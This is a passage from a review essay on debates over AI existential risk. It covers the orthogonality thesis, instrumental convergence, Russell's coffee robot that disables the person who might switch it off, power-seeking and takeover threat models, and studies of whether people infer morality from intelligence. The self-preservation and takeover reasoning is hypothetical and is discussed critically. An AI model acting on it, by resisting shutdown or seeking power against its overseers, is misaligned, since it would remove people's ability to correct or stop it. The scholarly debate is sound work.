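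The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who worked at Facebook, made a similar case in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argued that intelligence no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do, and that AI systems did not need a survival instinct because, unlike animals, they did not evolve. They also pointed to other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, and orangutans are largely solitary. In both species it is the males who fight for dominance, so Zador and LeCun suggested that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

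These arguments work against anyone who believes that cleverness by itself makes a machine want to rule, but Bostrom didn't believe that. Pinker's premise that goals are "extraneous" to intelligence is very close to the orthogonality thesis, and Bostrom's graph includes both shmoos and paperclip machines. Instrumental convergence doesn't assume a wish to dominate either. The indifferent planner in the table chose C without one. Alex Turner, who was trying to prove mathematical results about convergence, also pointed out in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun* that although evolution produces survival instincts, it doesn't follow that nothing else can.

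Another of Pinker's arguments does address the competence version. He mentioned an AI that maintains the water level behind a dam and floods a town, and called such scenarios self-refuting because they require people who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but "so moronic" that they put it in charge without testing it. They also require a machine that can transmute elements but makes elementary mistakes about what we meant. He wrote that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence", not an optional extra.

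His claim about the machine doesn't apply to an indifferent one. Machine A in the earlier dam example had no conflicting goals to balance, and it filled the reservoir even when it foresaw the flood. His point about the builders is better, since engineers do test what they build and generally try to prevent harm. LeCun relied on the same point when he argued with Stuart Russell.

### Russell's coffee robot

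Russell had told Vanity Fair that LeCun's claim that machines would have no reason to preserve themselves was "simply and mathematically false", because a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. When LeCun posted the Scientific American article on Facebook in 2019, Russell replied there with a more exact version of the argument. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records his reply. He described a toy mathematical model in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee and a "human" has some chance, however small, of switching it off. The robot has a button that switches off the human, and its best policy is to press it.

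Suppose the robot assigns a value of 1 to delivering the coffee and 0 to everything else, and the person has a 1% chance of switching it off on the way. Leaving the person alone has an expected value of 0.99. Pressing the button removes that risk and has an expected value of 1, so the robot presses it, even though nobody has given it hatred, a survival instinct or a love of power.

This answers the objection in Zador and LeCun's article that a machine without an evolved drive would have no reason to overpower anyone. But it doesn't show that real robots would do what the toy robot does. Zador questioned whether switching off the human is the best solution, since people might retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. He added that an omnipotent robot would have many gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off switch.

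If attacking the person carried a 5% risk of fatal retaliation, pressing the button would be worth only 0.95, and the robot would leave the person alone. Russell replied that pressing the button really is the best solution in the model as he defined it, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid. Zador's objection works well for a robot of ordinary abilities, but the risk of retaliation presumably falls as the robot becomes more capable. If the risk drops below 1%, pressing the button is again the better choice. As with the spillway, a little concern for the person would be a more dependable safeguard, because it wouldn't weaken as the robot became more capable.

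LeCun replied that the robot's reason to stay switched on disappears once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of a single cup, but a robot responsible for the office coffee every morning would still have a reason to stay on. He also argued that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired ones. That may be true of animals, but Bostrom's taxpayers don't need a strong urge to file, and the toy robot has no drives, weak or strong. It only compares 0.99 with 1.

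LeCun's main reply was that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards, which he compared to building cars without brakes. If the safeguards failed, he said, people could change the objective or build a second machine whose only job was to neutralise the first. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook, his own employer, stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell said this proved his point, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. He compared the damage to what economists call externalities, the harm that falls on things an objective leaves out.

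LeCun found the Facebook story unremarkable because people had noticed a bad side effect and corrected it. The case supports both men, since intelligent people gave a powerful system a bad objective and then replaced it. But they could replace it because the system did nothing to stop them, and the coffee argument gives a reason a more capable system might. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the exchange, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of solving the problem, while Russell was not.

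In slides from 2020, Russell wrote of existing methods, "The better the AI, the worse the outcome!" As a remedy, he proposed a machine that aims to satisfy human preferences, is uncertain what they are, and treats human behaviour as evidence about them. The best policy for such a machine is to defer to people, ask permission and let them switch it off. Someone reaching for the switch is evidence that the machine is about to do something they don't want. Russell expected outcomes to improve as machines of this kind became more capable.

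Turner thought the whole debate was confused because neither side was discussing the right question. In his view, they should have asked how likely it is, given the actual world and some beliefs about what objective an AI might have, that seeking power is the best policy or that a system would learn to seek it. Several philosophers have since tried to answer that question more carefully.

### From useful to worth pursuing

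In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow first questions Bostrom's inference that an AI is likely to pursue resources because they would be useful to it. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he might fail and he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. In the same way, resources could be useful to an AI without being worth pursuing. If its only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to hoard resources would delay the milk.

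Some defenders reply that acquiring resources would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes there are few is already assuming something about the agent's desires. This is correct, but it does little to ease the worry about an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible and can send out one self-copying probe that brings back a galaxy's worth of metal. The defenders' reply works for some goals and not for others, so its strength depends on which goals are likely.

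Gallow tested this by supposing that we know nothing about the desires of a superintelligence he called Sia. He treated her desires as a random draw, with no outcome favoured in advance and her attitude to each outcome independent of her attitude to the others. On these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two acts. When she has three or more to choose from, she can be more likely to prefer some than others, and Gallow found three biases of this kind.

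Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. If act A leads to outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, Gallow measures how little it leaves to chance by

‖P_A‖ = √(p₁² + p₂² + …)

An act with one certain outcome scores 1, and an act with four equally likely outcomes scores 0.5. A gamble mixes outcomes Sia may love with outcomes she may hate, so its value to her will probably be middling. A sure thing could be anywhere from wonderful to terrible, so it is more likely to be her best option, and also more likely to be her worst. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, their chances of being her best option are roughly 38%, 33% and 29%, a real but not large bias.

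Sia is also biased towards keeping her desires as they are, and towards acts that leave her more choices later. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a room where she can pick any of three. If her desires are random, there is a three in four chance that her favourite outcome is behind the second door. Gallow denies that having more choices is the same as surviving or gaining power, though they may overlap in particular decisions. The bias towards more choices therefore supports Bostrom less than it seems to, even though an agent that has been switched off makes no further choices. Gallow found no general bias towards survival, self-enhancement, better technology or resources. If Sia is a very disruptive agent, staying alive may even leave more to chance than dying.

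Gallow concluded that these biases support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe weakly at best. But he also proved that if Sia has n acts to choose from and may care about how an outcome comes about as well as the outcome itself, the chance that she picks any particular act is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. With three acts, that is at least 25%. If one of them would wipe out humanity, nobody should build Sia, whether or not she is biased toward that act. The figure depends, however, on how one divides up her options and on the assumption that her desires are random, which Gallow granted for the sake of argument.

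Thorstad disputes the same inference without assuming random desires. He distinguishes Goal Realization, the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals, from Goal Pursuit, the claim that the agent will actually seek power. Goal Pursuit is much harder to establish, because agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one of them. A catastrophe would also require agents willing to disempower all of humanity to gain power.

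The worked example supports him up to a point. The cut-off for w is the extra output divided by the extra harm, so if plan C did 8,000 units of harm instead of 80, any w above 0.005 would keep the planner at B. For a given gain, then, it takes less concern to prevent a worse catastrophe. But the cut-off also rises with the gain, and Bostrom's superintelligence stands to gain a large part of the observable universe. If C offered 4,000 units of extra output for those 8,000 units of harm, the cut-off would return to 0.5. A system that refused to do certain things however large the gain would have no cut-off, and many people refuse to commit murder in this way.

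Nathaniel Sharadin raises a different challenge in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. He argues that Bostrom needs to explain what it means for an act to promote a goal, and that two leading accounts, one based on probability and one on fit, fail to support Bostrom's alarming conclusion. Sharadin also observes that philosophers have usually drawn optimistic conclusions from this kind of reasoning. On one common reading, Kant argued that beings with limited powers will sometimes need help whatever their goals are, so each has a reason to want a world where people help one another. This reasoning may not apply to a superintelligence that needs nobody's help. But even if Bostrom's argument succeeds, Sharadin's reconstruction of it shows only that an agent has a reason to acquire extreme levels of resources, which other reasons could outweigh.

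*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), is the most favourable of these recent assessments. Tarsney finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But he thinks it may not help us predict much, because we can't always say which of two options, such as a seat in parliament or a ton of gold, gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. The claim becomes more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This fits Bostrom's own qualifications, and it means that the thesis is more useful for the kind of system Hawking had in mind than for weak systems.

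### How far real systems would resemble the planner

The planner in the table compares every plan it can find and takes the one with the highest score. Grace doubts that real AI systems would have to work this way. Perfect maximisation takes more computation than any physical system could manage, so everything that pursues goals, including people, only approximates it. She describes a range that starts with a thermostat and ends with a system that keeps your room at 68 degrees by buying research, influencing your culture and building a mining empire. A system near the thermostat end might reliably tidy a house or make Walmart more profitable without looking for strange new ways to do it, such as plan C in the table.

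Defenders reply that companies will pay for systems that work out for themselves how to reach a goal. Grace agrees that there is some pressure towards such systems, but she also sees pressure against them. If strong maximisers tend to do things their owners didn't want, the most profitable system will be a milder one. Employers already tend to prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. She also imagined that demand might remain mostly for systems like GPT and DALL-E, the text and image generators of the time, which transform an input without trying to bring anything about. That possibility has held up poorly, since AI companies have put enormous effort into agents that carry out long tasks, though an agent can work hard at a task without having any goals beyond it.

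The time span of a system's goals matters for the same reason. Someone who mainly wants to win the timed chess game they are playing shouldn't spend that time raising money for better chess training. Grace argues that only goals about the distant future give a system much reason to take over the universe. Grace adds that customers may have little use for such goals, since people plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years. This fits LeCun's remark about the delivered coffee. But Grace allows that training might produce long-term goals that nobody intended.

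Writers also disagree about how close a system's goals would need to be to human values. Torres warns that even a slight misalignment in a superintelligence could cause human extinction, just as dialling nine of the ten digits of a phone number correctly doesn't reach someone 90% similar to the person you wanted. Grace compares learning values to learning faces. A face without a nose looks terrible, but image generators trained on many photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. People's values also differ, and she sees no obvious reason why an AI that differed from us by a similar amount would be a disaster. Her comparison seems closer to how developers now build AI, but image generators show only that a system can learn a pattern. A system might learn what people value without adopting those values as its goals.

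Finally, a system that wanted to take over would have to be able to. Pinker wrote that without human cooperation even a power-hungry AI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat", but the Future of Life Institute argued that it could hire people over the internet. Grace is also doubtful, arguing that humans dominate other animals largely because they share and store up discoveries, and that one brilliant individual adds very little. A genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took around a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

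A system somewhat cleverer than any person might therefore be much less powerful than a whole society, especially if its earnings went to its owners and it had no legal rights. Grace gives this as a reason to doubt that a few such systems could suddenly take over, but she does not rule out many of them gaining power over a longer period. Her best guess is that AI systems would easily outdo people at learning what humanity already knows and at coordinating with one another.

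## Who is accused of confusing intelligence with morality

Pinker complained that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with motivation. The charge of confusing intelligence with morality is different, and both sides can make it. Defenders of the competence argument accuse optimists of assuming that an intelligent machine will be kind. A critic can answer that the argument works only because its defenders define "intelligence" to exclude morality. Other critics object to ranking minds from lower to higher at all, because people have often used such rankings to decide who should rule.

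### Optimists who expect a smarter machine to be kinder

*Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (Fox and Shulman, 2010) states the defenders' answer to the optimists in its title. LessWrong's *Benevolence* (2012), a wiki entry that Joshua Fox edited with others, summarises the reasoning, starting with why people are kind to one another. Often they are kind out of self-interest. You help a neighbour because he will help you back, because you want a reputation for being helpful, or because your society punishes people who behave badly. Some people go further and come to value the welfare of others for its own sake. An optimist might expect a clever machine to develop in the same way, first noticing that cooperation is useful to it and later coming to care about others for their own sake.

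The entry's answer is that being kind is in one's own interest only among rough equals. If a machine were far more capable than we are, our rewards and punishments would hardly matter to it. In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010), the writer Lincoln Cannon recounts a talk on the same theme in which Fox used the way people treat horses as an example. Cannon objected that the animal rights movement is gaining influence. But horses have no more power over us than they used to, so if we treat them better now, it is because some people care about them. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that being kind to the weak is in the interest of the strong.

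The entry also argues that a powerful machine probably wouldn't come to care about people. A machine that wants paperclips can foresee that it would make fewer of them if it came to want human welfare instead, so it has a reason to avoid the change. This argument is less convincing, because people who learn to care about others rarely decide to do so. They come to care over years of living with other people, whether or not caring serves the goals they had before. A machine could also change without choosing to, even if it had a reason to avoid the change, especially while its developers are still training it. The argument is stronger for a machine that already controls its own goals.

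Fox's modest conclusion was that we should not rely on benevolence appearing by itself and should work carefully to build it in. Cannon completely agreed, though he disputed much of the reasoning.

The charge of confusion fits only someone who assumes that an intelligent agent will be good without noticing that this needs an argument. An optimist who disagrees with Fox and Shulman may have such an argument, even if it is wrong. Socrates argued that virtue is a form of knowledge and that nobody does wrong knowingly. Dung describes two modern arguments for a similar conclusion. One holds that intelligence and the ability to reason morally depend on each other, and the other combines moral realism with moral internalism.

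The charge also doesn't fit people who say that intelligence and morality *should* go together. University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* urges readers to think of general intelligence and moral reasoning as "a package", but it means this as a condition of safety. It argues that if we give machines general intelligence, we will need to give them moral authority too. This is nearly the opposite of the optimist's view that moral reasoning comes automatically with intelligence, in which case nobody would need to supply it.

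Even if greater intelligence made minds kinder, they might not be kinder to humans. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, the philosopher David Pearce (2019) imagines a "full-spectrum" superintelligence with a godlike ability to take others' perspectives, but he denies that this ability would make it friendly to humans in particular. A mind that took a chicken's point of view as seriously as a farmer's might well want to change how the farmer lives. Pearce finds it unclear how a benevolent superintelligence could want "omnivorous killer apes" to go on walking the Earth in their present form.

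### Turning the charge on the argument

People who warn about paperclip machines do not literally confuse intelligence with morality, though a critic might say they are the ones who do. The second step of the argument is that a brilliant agent could have almost any final goal, so anyone who accepts it denies that intelligence brings morality. They may separate the two too sharply, but that is a different mistake.

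A weaker complaint is that they have separated intelligence from morality by definition. Armstrong was open about this. In the copy of his paper posted as *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics 1*, he compared the orthogonality thesis to Hume's claim about reason and morality, but said he was using the "normatively thinner concepts" of intelligence and final goals. He thought even "intelligence" had too many connotations and "efficiency" was a better word. He kept "superintelligence" because it was well established, but used it to mean "superefficient algorithm".

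The thesis that a superintelligence might not care about people becomes much less surprising if you replace "superintelligence" with "superefficient algorithm". The original wording sounds bolder, probably because "intelligence" ordinarily suggests good judgement and perhaps a little wisdom. So the critic is right that the thesis sounds bolder than it is, but the danger doesn't depend on which word is used.

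Armstrong's definition also excludes less than the critic might think. Moral competence is the ability to work out what is right, and moral motivation is being moved to do it. A good planner needs at least part of the competence, because it has to predict what people will find outrageous. For example, a machine that needs a town council to approve its dam has to know what the councillors consider fair. That may not be the same as knowing what is fair, particularly if moral realism is true. Still, under the narrow definition, a machine can know a great deal about morality without caring about it. The critic's best reply is that a mind with enough moral competence would also acquire some moral motivation, and no definition can settle whether that is true.

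The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) came close to the weaker complaint in a BuzzFeed News essay, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. He discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI built to pick strawberries, which might destroy civilisation and cover the whole Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang found it odd that such a machine could solve problems no human could but couldn't step back and ask whether its plan was "really a good idea". He called the missing ability "insight", meaning the recognition of patterns in one's own behaviour, and proposed it as the best test of human-level cognition.

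The strawberry machine could pass much of this test. It could notice that it was covering more and more of the planet with strawberries, ask itself whether this was a good idea, and conclude that it was. It would need to care about something besides strawberries to reach a different answer. Chiang wrote that it ought to realise that the plan isn't in "its or anyone else's best interests". The plan is certainly bad for everyone else, but it is hard to say which of the machine's own interests it would harm. Cannon similarly asked whether an inflexible mind would count as superintelligent at all, which makes flexibility about goals part of what "superintelligent" means.

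Chiang's main example suggests that insight might not help much. He wrote that corporations are machines without insight, and that we already live among them. The people who run them are presumably capable of insight, he added, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. In that case, a corporation does harm despite having plenty of insight available. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made a similar point about Facebook in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He wrote that Facebook "knows" that people enjoy meaningful offline relationships, because it consists of people who know that, but it has no incentive to act on this. Alexander expected future superintelligences to be in much the same position. If anything, a corporation should be an easier case than a superintelligence, because its employees can object, resign or talk to a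 journalist.

### Whether talk of higher and lower intelligence ranks people

In Hawking's story, the engineer stands far above the ants, and a future AI might stand as far above us. The Cambridge philosopher Stephen Cave thinks we should be wary of such rankings because of how people have used them. *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) begins the history with Plato, who proposed that a philosopher should be king of the ideal state. Plato's pupil Aristotle then argued that people who possess reason are born to rule, and that anyone who lacks it is "a slave by nature". European colonisers later used this argument to claim that the peoples they conquered were mentally unfit to govern themselves.

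Early intelligence testing was also tied to eugenics and the ranking of races. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", believed that poor people were poor because of inferior intellects and should be discouraged from having children. During the First World War, psychologists gave IQ tests to 1.75 million US Army recruits, and in 1923 one of them, Carl Brigham, used the results to rank "races". Brigham later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial difference was baseless, but by then it had contributed to much stricter immigration laws. Cave takes no position on whether general intelligence exists, but he claims that the word "intelligent", like "brave", evaluates people as well as describing them.

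Cave finds traces of this in the debate about AI. In 2014, Hawking, Tegmark, Russell and the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote in a newspaper that everything civilisation has to offer "is a product of human intelligence". Cave replies that for most of the past two thousand years people would probably have considered this plainly false, as they often valued piety, hard work or moral virtue at least as highly as intelligence. Even Galton thought that achievement also took zeal and effort. Cave also argues that equating intelligence with dominance encourages fears of superintelligence. In a talk summarised by the Cambridge Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), he traced "doomsday" views of AI partly to how people have historically understood intelligence.

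The defenders' best reply is that the comparison with ants predicts what a powerful agent will do and doesn't justify it. If Hawking had thought that intelligence gave the engineer a right to flood the valley, he would have had no reason to warn us against ending up in the ants' position. *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* uses such comparisons only as forecasts. It recommends looking at how people treat cats and chickens to see how minds of very different ability might interact, but it doesn't defend factory farming. Its author's impression is that greater human intelligence hasn't made this treatment more ethical, whereas greater wealth has helped a little.

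The orthogonality thesis also conflicts with Aristotle's ranking, which assumes that superior reason makes someone fit to rule. If a brilliant machine could want nothing except paperclips, its brilliance doesn't make it fit to rule anyone. Cave's history is a bigger problem for an optimist who would hand important decisions to a machine because it is cleverer than we are.

But Cave gives defenders a reason to check their evidence. Their argument depends on the claim that intelligence brings power, and people who grew up with rankings of intelligence may accept that claim too easily. Colonisers treated their superior weapons and technology as proof of superior intellect, then used that supposed intellect to excuse conquest. Anyone who cites colonial conquests to show that more intelligent groups dominate less intelligent ones repeats the colonisers' inference. The conquests are relevant to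 a forecast about AI as examples of how the powerful treat the weak, but they don't show that intelligence was the source of the power.

Chiang was more interested in the people who were afraid than in the history of the word. He thought technology billionaires expected a superintelligence to stop at nothing because they had run their own companies that way, and he wrote that Silicon Valley had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He likened the feared machine to a startup founder, whereas Pinker likened it to an alpha male. Chiang accepted that the fears were probably genuine but denied that this made the threat real.

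Alexander replied that the idea did not come from Silicon Valley. Bostrom developed it at Oxford and Yudkowsky, Alexander thought, in Chicago, and the billionaires took it up later. He also showed how easy it is to invent this kind of explanation for other beliefs. One could say, for instance, that nuclear physicists believed in chain reactions because they were living in one, in which a discovery led to a letter to President Roosevelt, the letter to a project, and the project to a bomb. The origin of a belief can be a reason to examine it more carefully, but chain reactions are real regardless of why physicists believed in them.

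Alexander's reply does not refute most of Chiang's essay, because he was mainly worried about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. Chiang later told Ezra Klein that most of our fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it, according to University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. One can share that worry and also accept the competence argument, since a company that puts market share above everything else is fairly likely to build a machine that does the same.

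### Do people infer goodness from intelligence?

Defenders who accuse optimists of confusing intelligence with goodness are making a psychological claim, and two British researchers have tested it. Myers and Everett's *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026) reports nine studies with a stated total of 3,895 participants. They pre-registered all nine, recording their plans in advance, which left less room to select favourable results afterwards.

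Four of the studies were pilots. The supplement to *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* describes one in which some participants read that AI would probably become far more intelligent than the cleverest human, and others read that it would never match human intelligence. Those who read the first text expected future AI to be more moral and more trustworthy, but also more dangerous.

The main studies used short descriptions of a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI. In Study 1a, participants read that experts had given the agent a wide range of tests and found its intelligence either extremely high or very low, and that people who knew Tom, or had independently tested OmegaAI, agreed. The researchers told participants to assume that these assessments were entirely correct. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how intelligent, moral, trustworthy and dangerous they thought the agent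 would be. Other participants read the same kind of text about the agent's morality.

Participants rated the highly intelligent agents as clearly more moral (F(1,320) = 39.95, partial eta squared 0.11). The description of the agent's intelligence accounted for about 11% of the variation in morality ratings that the other factors left unexplained. Participants also inferred intelligence from described morality, and this effect was slightly stronger (partial eta squared 0.15). They thought the immoral Tom was particularly stupid.

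These results could reflect a vague sense that good qualities come together. In Study 1b, Myers and Everett tested whether people expect more intelligence to *bring* more morality, using what they call an augmentation design. Participants first rated an agent of very low intelligence. They then read about a breakthrough (a pill for Tom, an advance in machine learning for OmegaAI) that quickly raised its intelligence to a superhuman level, and rated it again. The text did not mention any change in its morals. Morality ratings rose, and the increase was 0.89 points larger for OmegaAI than for Tom. If the statistical model used the human as its baseline, as the pattern of results suggests, Tom's rating rose by only about 0.2 points and OmegaAI's by about 1.1.

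Studies 2a and 2b measured moral competence and moral motivation separately, because "moral" in the earlier studies could have meant only "good at working out what is right", which people could reasonably expect a smarter agent to be. The competence questions covered how well the agent understood moral norms, predicted good and bad outcomes, and justified its actions. The motivation questions covered how much it cared about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. The researchers also defined intelligence more narrowly, as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent was working towards, which is very close to what Bostrom and Armstrong meant.

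In Study 2a, high intelligence had a very large effect on perceived moral competence (partial eta squared 0.50) and a smaller but substantial effect on perceived moral motivation (0.16). In Study 2b, which repeated the augmentation, expected competence rose about equally for Tom and OmegaAI, but expected motivation rose about twice as much for OmegaAI. Although participants had just read that intelligence meant only being good at reaching one's goals, they still expected a more intelligent machine to care more about people.

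Participants in Study 3 directly rated how much they expected the breakthrough to change each quality, on a slider from −50 (drastically reduced) to 50 (drastically increased). The table gives Cohen's d, which is the average expected change divided by the spread of the answers. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Expected change after the rise in intelligence | OmegaAI | Tom |
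|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Moral motivation | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Danger | 0.46 | 0.20 |

When participants thought about the change explicitly, they expected about as much moral improvement in Tom as in OmegaAI, so the larger effect for AI in the earlier studies may depend on how researchers ask the question. They also expected OmegaAI to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous. These expectations are compatible, since you might trust a surgeon more than a first-year student and still think the surgeon could do more damage if she wanted to. People who expected a larger rise in moral motivation tended to expect more trustworthiness and less danger.

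The findings on danger were otherwise mixed. Greater intelligence made AI seem more dangerous in three of the pilots, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of the fourth. Greater intelligence had no significant effect on perceived danger in Studies 1a and 2a, and in Study 2b OmegaAI seemed very slightly less dangerous after the breakthrough. So people expect a smarter machine to be kinder, but this doesn't reliably make them feel safer.

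The design has several limits. Participants were nearly all British, and they rated imaginary agents about which they knew almost nothing. Someone told only that OmegaAI is brilliant has little else on which to base a rating of its morality. The main studies also compared very low intelligence with very high. A participant might think that a very stupid machine can't be moral at all, without believing that morality keeps increasing with intelligence. Two of the pilots partly address this problem, because they began with an AI comparable to current models, and participants still expected it to become more moral as it became more intelligent. The measure of motivation was also imperfect, because one of its three questions asked whether the agent was "unbiased and impartial", which people may associate with a calculator as readily as with a moral person.

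Some participants may also have assumed that a company able to make OmegaAI brilliant would work to make it decent too. Myers and Everett think their augmentation design makes this explanation less likely, because the breakthrough concerned only intelligence. But the assumption would be reasonable for real products. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable AI systems now on the market tend to agree better with human moral judgements, and they attribute this largely to deliberate and expensive safety training. Someone who expects a chatbot to behave better because it is smarter may therefore be right about its behaviour but wrong about the cause, and would badly misjudge a powerful system whose developers had skipped the training.

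Myers and Everett describe their participants as resisting the orthogonality thesis, though they concede that this falls short of fully rejecting it. The thesis is about what is possible, but the researchers asked participants only what they expect. They also didn't study the professional sceptics, such as Pinker and LeCun, whom defenders most often accuse of the confusion. Both men insist that intelligence doesn't supply goals, so they aren't making the mistake that participants made about Tom and OmegaAI, even if their arguments are wrong in other ways.

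## Whether the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses

Myers and Everett told some of their participants that intelligence meant only skill at reaching one's goals, but those participants still expected a more intelligent machine to care more about people. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, philosophers at Eindhoven University of Technology, think that people who warn about AI also slide between a narrow and a broad sense of the word. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the case for extinction risk to two premises and a conclusion:

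- Singularity claim: people may realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
- Orthogonality thesis: any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
- Conclusion: superintelligent AI poses a risk of human extinction.

They think each premise is true on a charitable reading. But they object that these readings use "intelligence" in different senses, which makes the argument invalid. For the same reason, it doesn't follow from "a feather is light" and "nothing light is dark" that no feather is dark.

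Müller and Cannon read the singularity claim as being about general intelligence and the orthogonality thesis as being about instrumental intelligence. Bostrom defines a superintelligence by comparison with people, so they picture a mind like ours with more of every ability, including the ability to reflect on its own goals. Instrumental intelligence is the kind found in the formal models that AI researchers have traditionally used, where designers supply the reward function and it stays the same however clever the system becomes. Müller and Cannon quote the philosopher O. B. Vassend, who points out that decision theory allows an agent to update its utilities while leaving its probabilities alone. Machine A in the earlier dam example would then be free to reconsider the zero it gives to a drowned village.

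The obvious answer is that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so whatever is true of instrumental intelligence is also true of general intelligence. Critics reply that this holds only for the instrumental part, and that a superintelligence would also have the other parts, which might affect its goals.

### Trying one sense in both premises

Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using a single sense of "intelligence" throughout. If that sense is general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes the claim that even a mind able to examine its goals could have any goal. They find this hard to believe, because someone brought up to count grains of sand could later think about it and stop. A defender would have to say that a superintelligence could not or would not reflect on its goals, would never revise them, or would revise them and then fail to act. But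 people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, so Müller and Cannon conclude that the thesis would need "very substantial new arguments".

If the single sense is instrumental intelligence, they think the singularity claim is hard to defend. Some machines already have superhuman instrumental skill. DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess and Go better than any person, but it threatens nobody because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, like the chess robot in Omohundro's story, a program would have to take account of things outside the game, such as electricity, off switches and the people who control them. They regard the ability to consider things beyond the original task as a mark of general intelligence, and they ask why a machine with that ability wouldn't also consider whether its goal was worth pursuing.

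Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, much improved Go program. People who warn about AI accept that such a program could think that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they apparently don't accept that it could think that stabbing someone hurts, that it is responsible for its actions, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason to allow the first group of thoughts and exclude the second.

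They also compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep deciding what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. This comparison doesn't quite support their argument. The general changes only an instrumental goal, because her aim was always to win the war. Their other example, an adult who lets a child win at chess so that both enjoy the game, has the same weakness. Before the game began, the adult presumably already cared more about the child's enjoyment than about winning. Both people move between wider and narrower frames without acquiring a new final goal, and a paperclip machine might do the same.

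Müller and Cannon consider two extra assumptions that might rescue the argument. One is that no goal is better than any other, so a superintelligence could not discover a better one by reflecting. They reply that anyone who calls extinction a "risk" would then only be reporting their own ethics. The other is that a superintelligence might see what is right without being moved to do it. They ask whether this is possible, and whether a superintelligence without motivation could exist or would be dangerous. Much of this fails to address the argument, because the paperclip machine has plenty of motivation but no moral motivation.

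They accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, perhaps a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly. They deny only that this would involve a general superintelligence, and they add that they "could well be wrong somewhere" and that the risk deserves study.

### Cognitive power and getting things done

In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, a point-by-point response to an essay by Lukas Gloor, Magnus Vinding had earlier objected to a different shift in the meaning of "intelligence". Gloor defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By that definition, a more intelligent system is necessarily better at achieving its goals. But AI researchers work on cognitive abilities, which Vinding argues are only one part of the ability to achieve goals.

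If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, our cars would go no faster and our power stations would produce no more energy. We might improve them sooner, but many machines already reach 15 to 40% of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so their efficiency could double at most twice. Cleverness differs from the ability to achieve goals, and Vinding compares sliding between these two senses of "intelligence" to a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone defends a modest claim when challenged and then goes back to relying on a bold one. Here the modest claim is that whatever is best at achieving goals will achieve them, and the bold claim is that a sufficiently clever computer program will achieve its goals.

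This objection challenges the link between cleverness and power, whereas Müller and Cannon challenge the link between the two premises. It gives good reason to doubt that clever software would quickly transform the economy, but less reason to think that people could keep control of it, because outwitting people rarely requires better technology than they have. A fraudster who empties a pension fund, for example, uses the same banks and telephones as his victims.

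### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied to the paper within months. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he argues that both premises need only instrumental intelligence and goes through the four options Müller and Cannon offered defenders.

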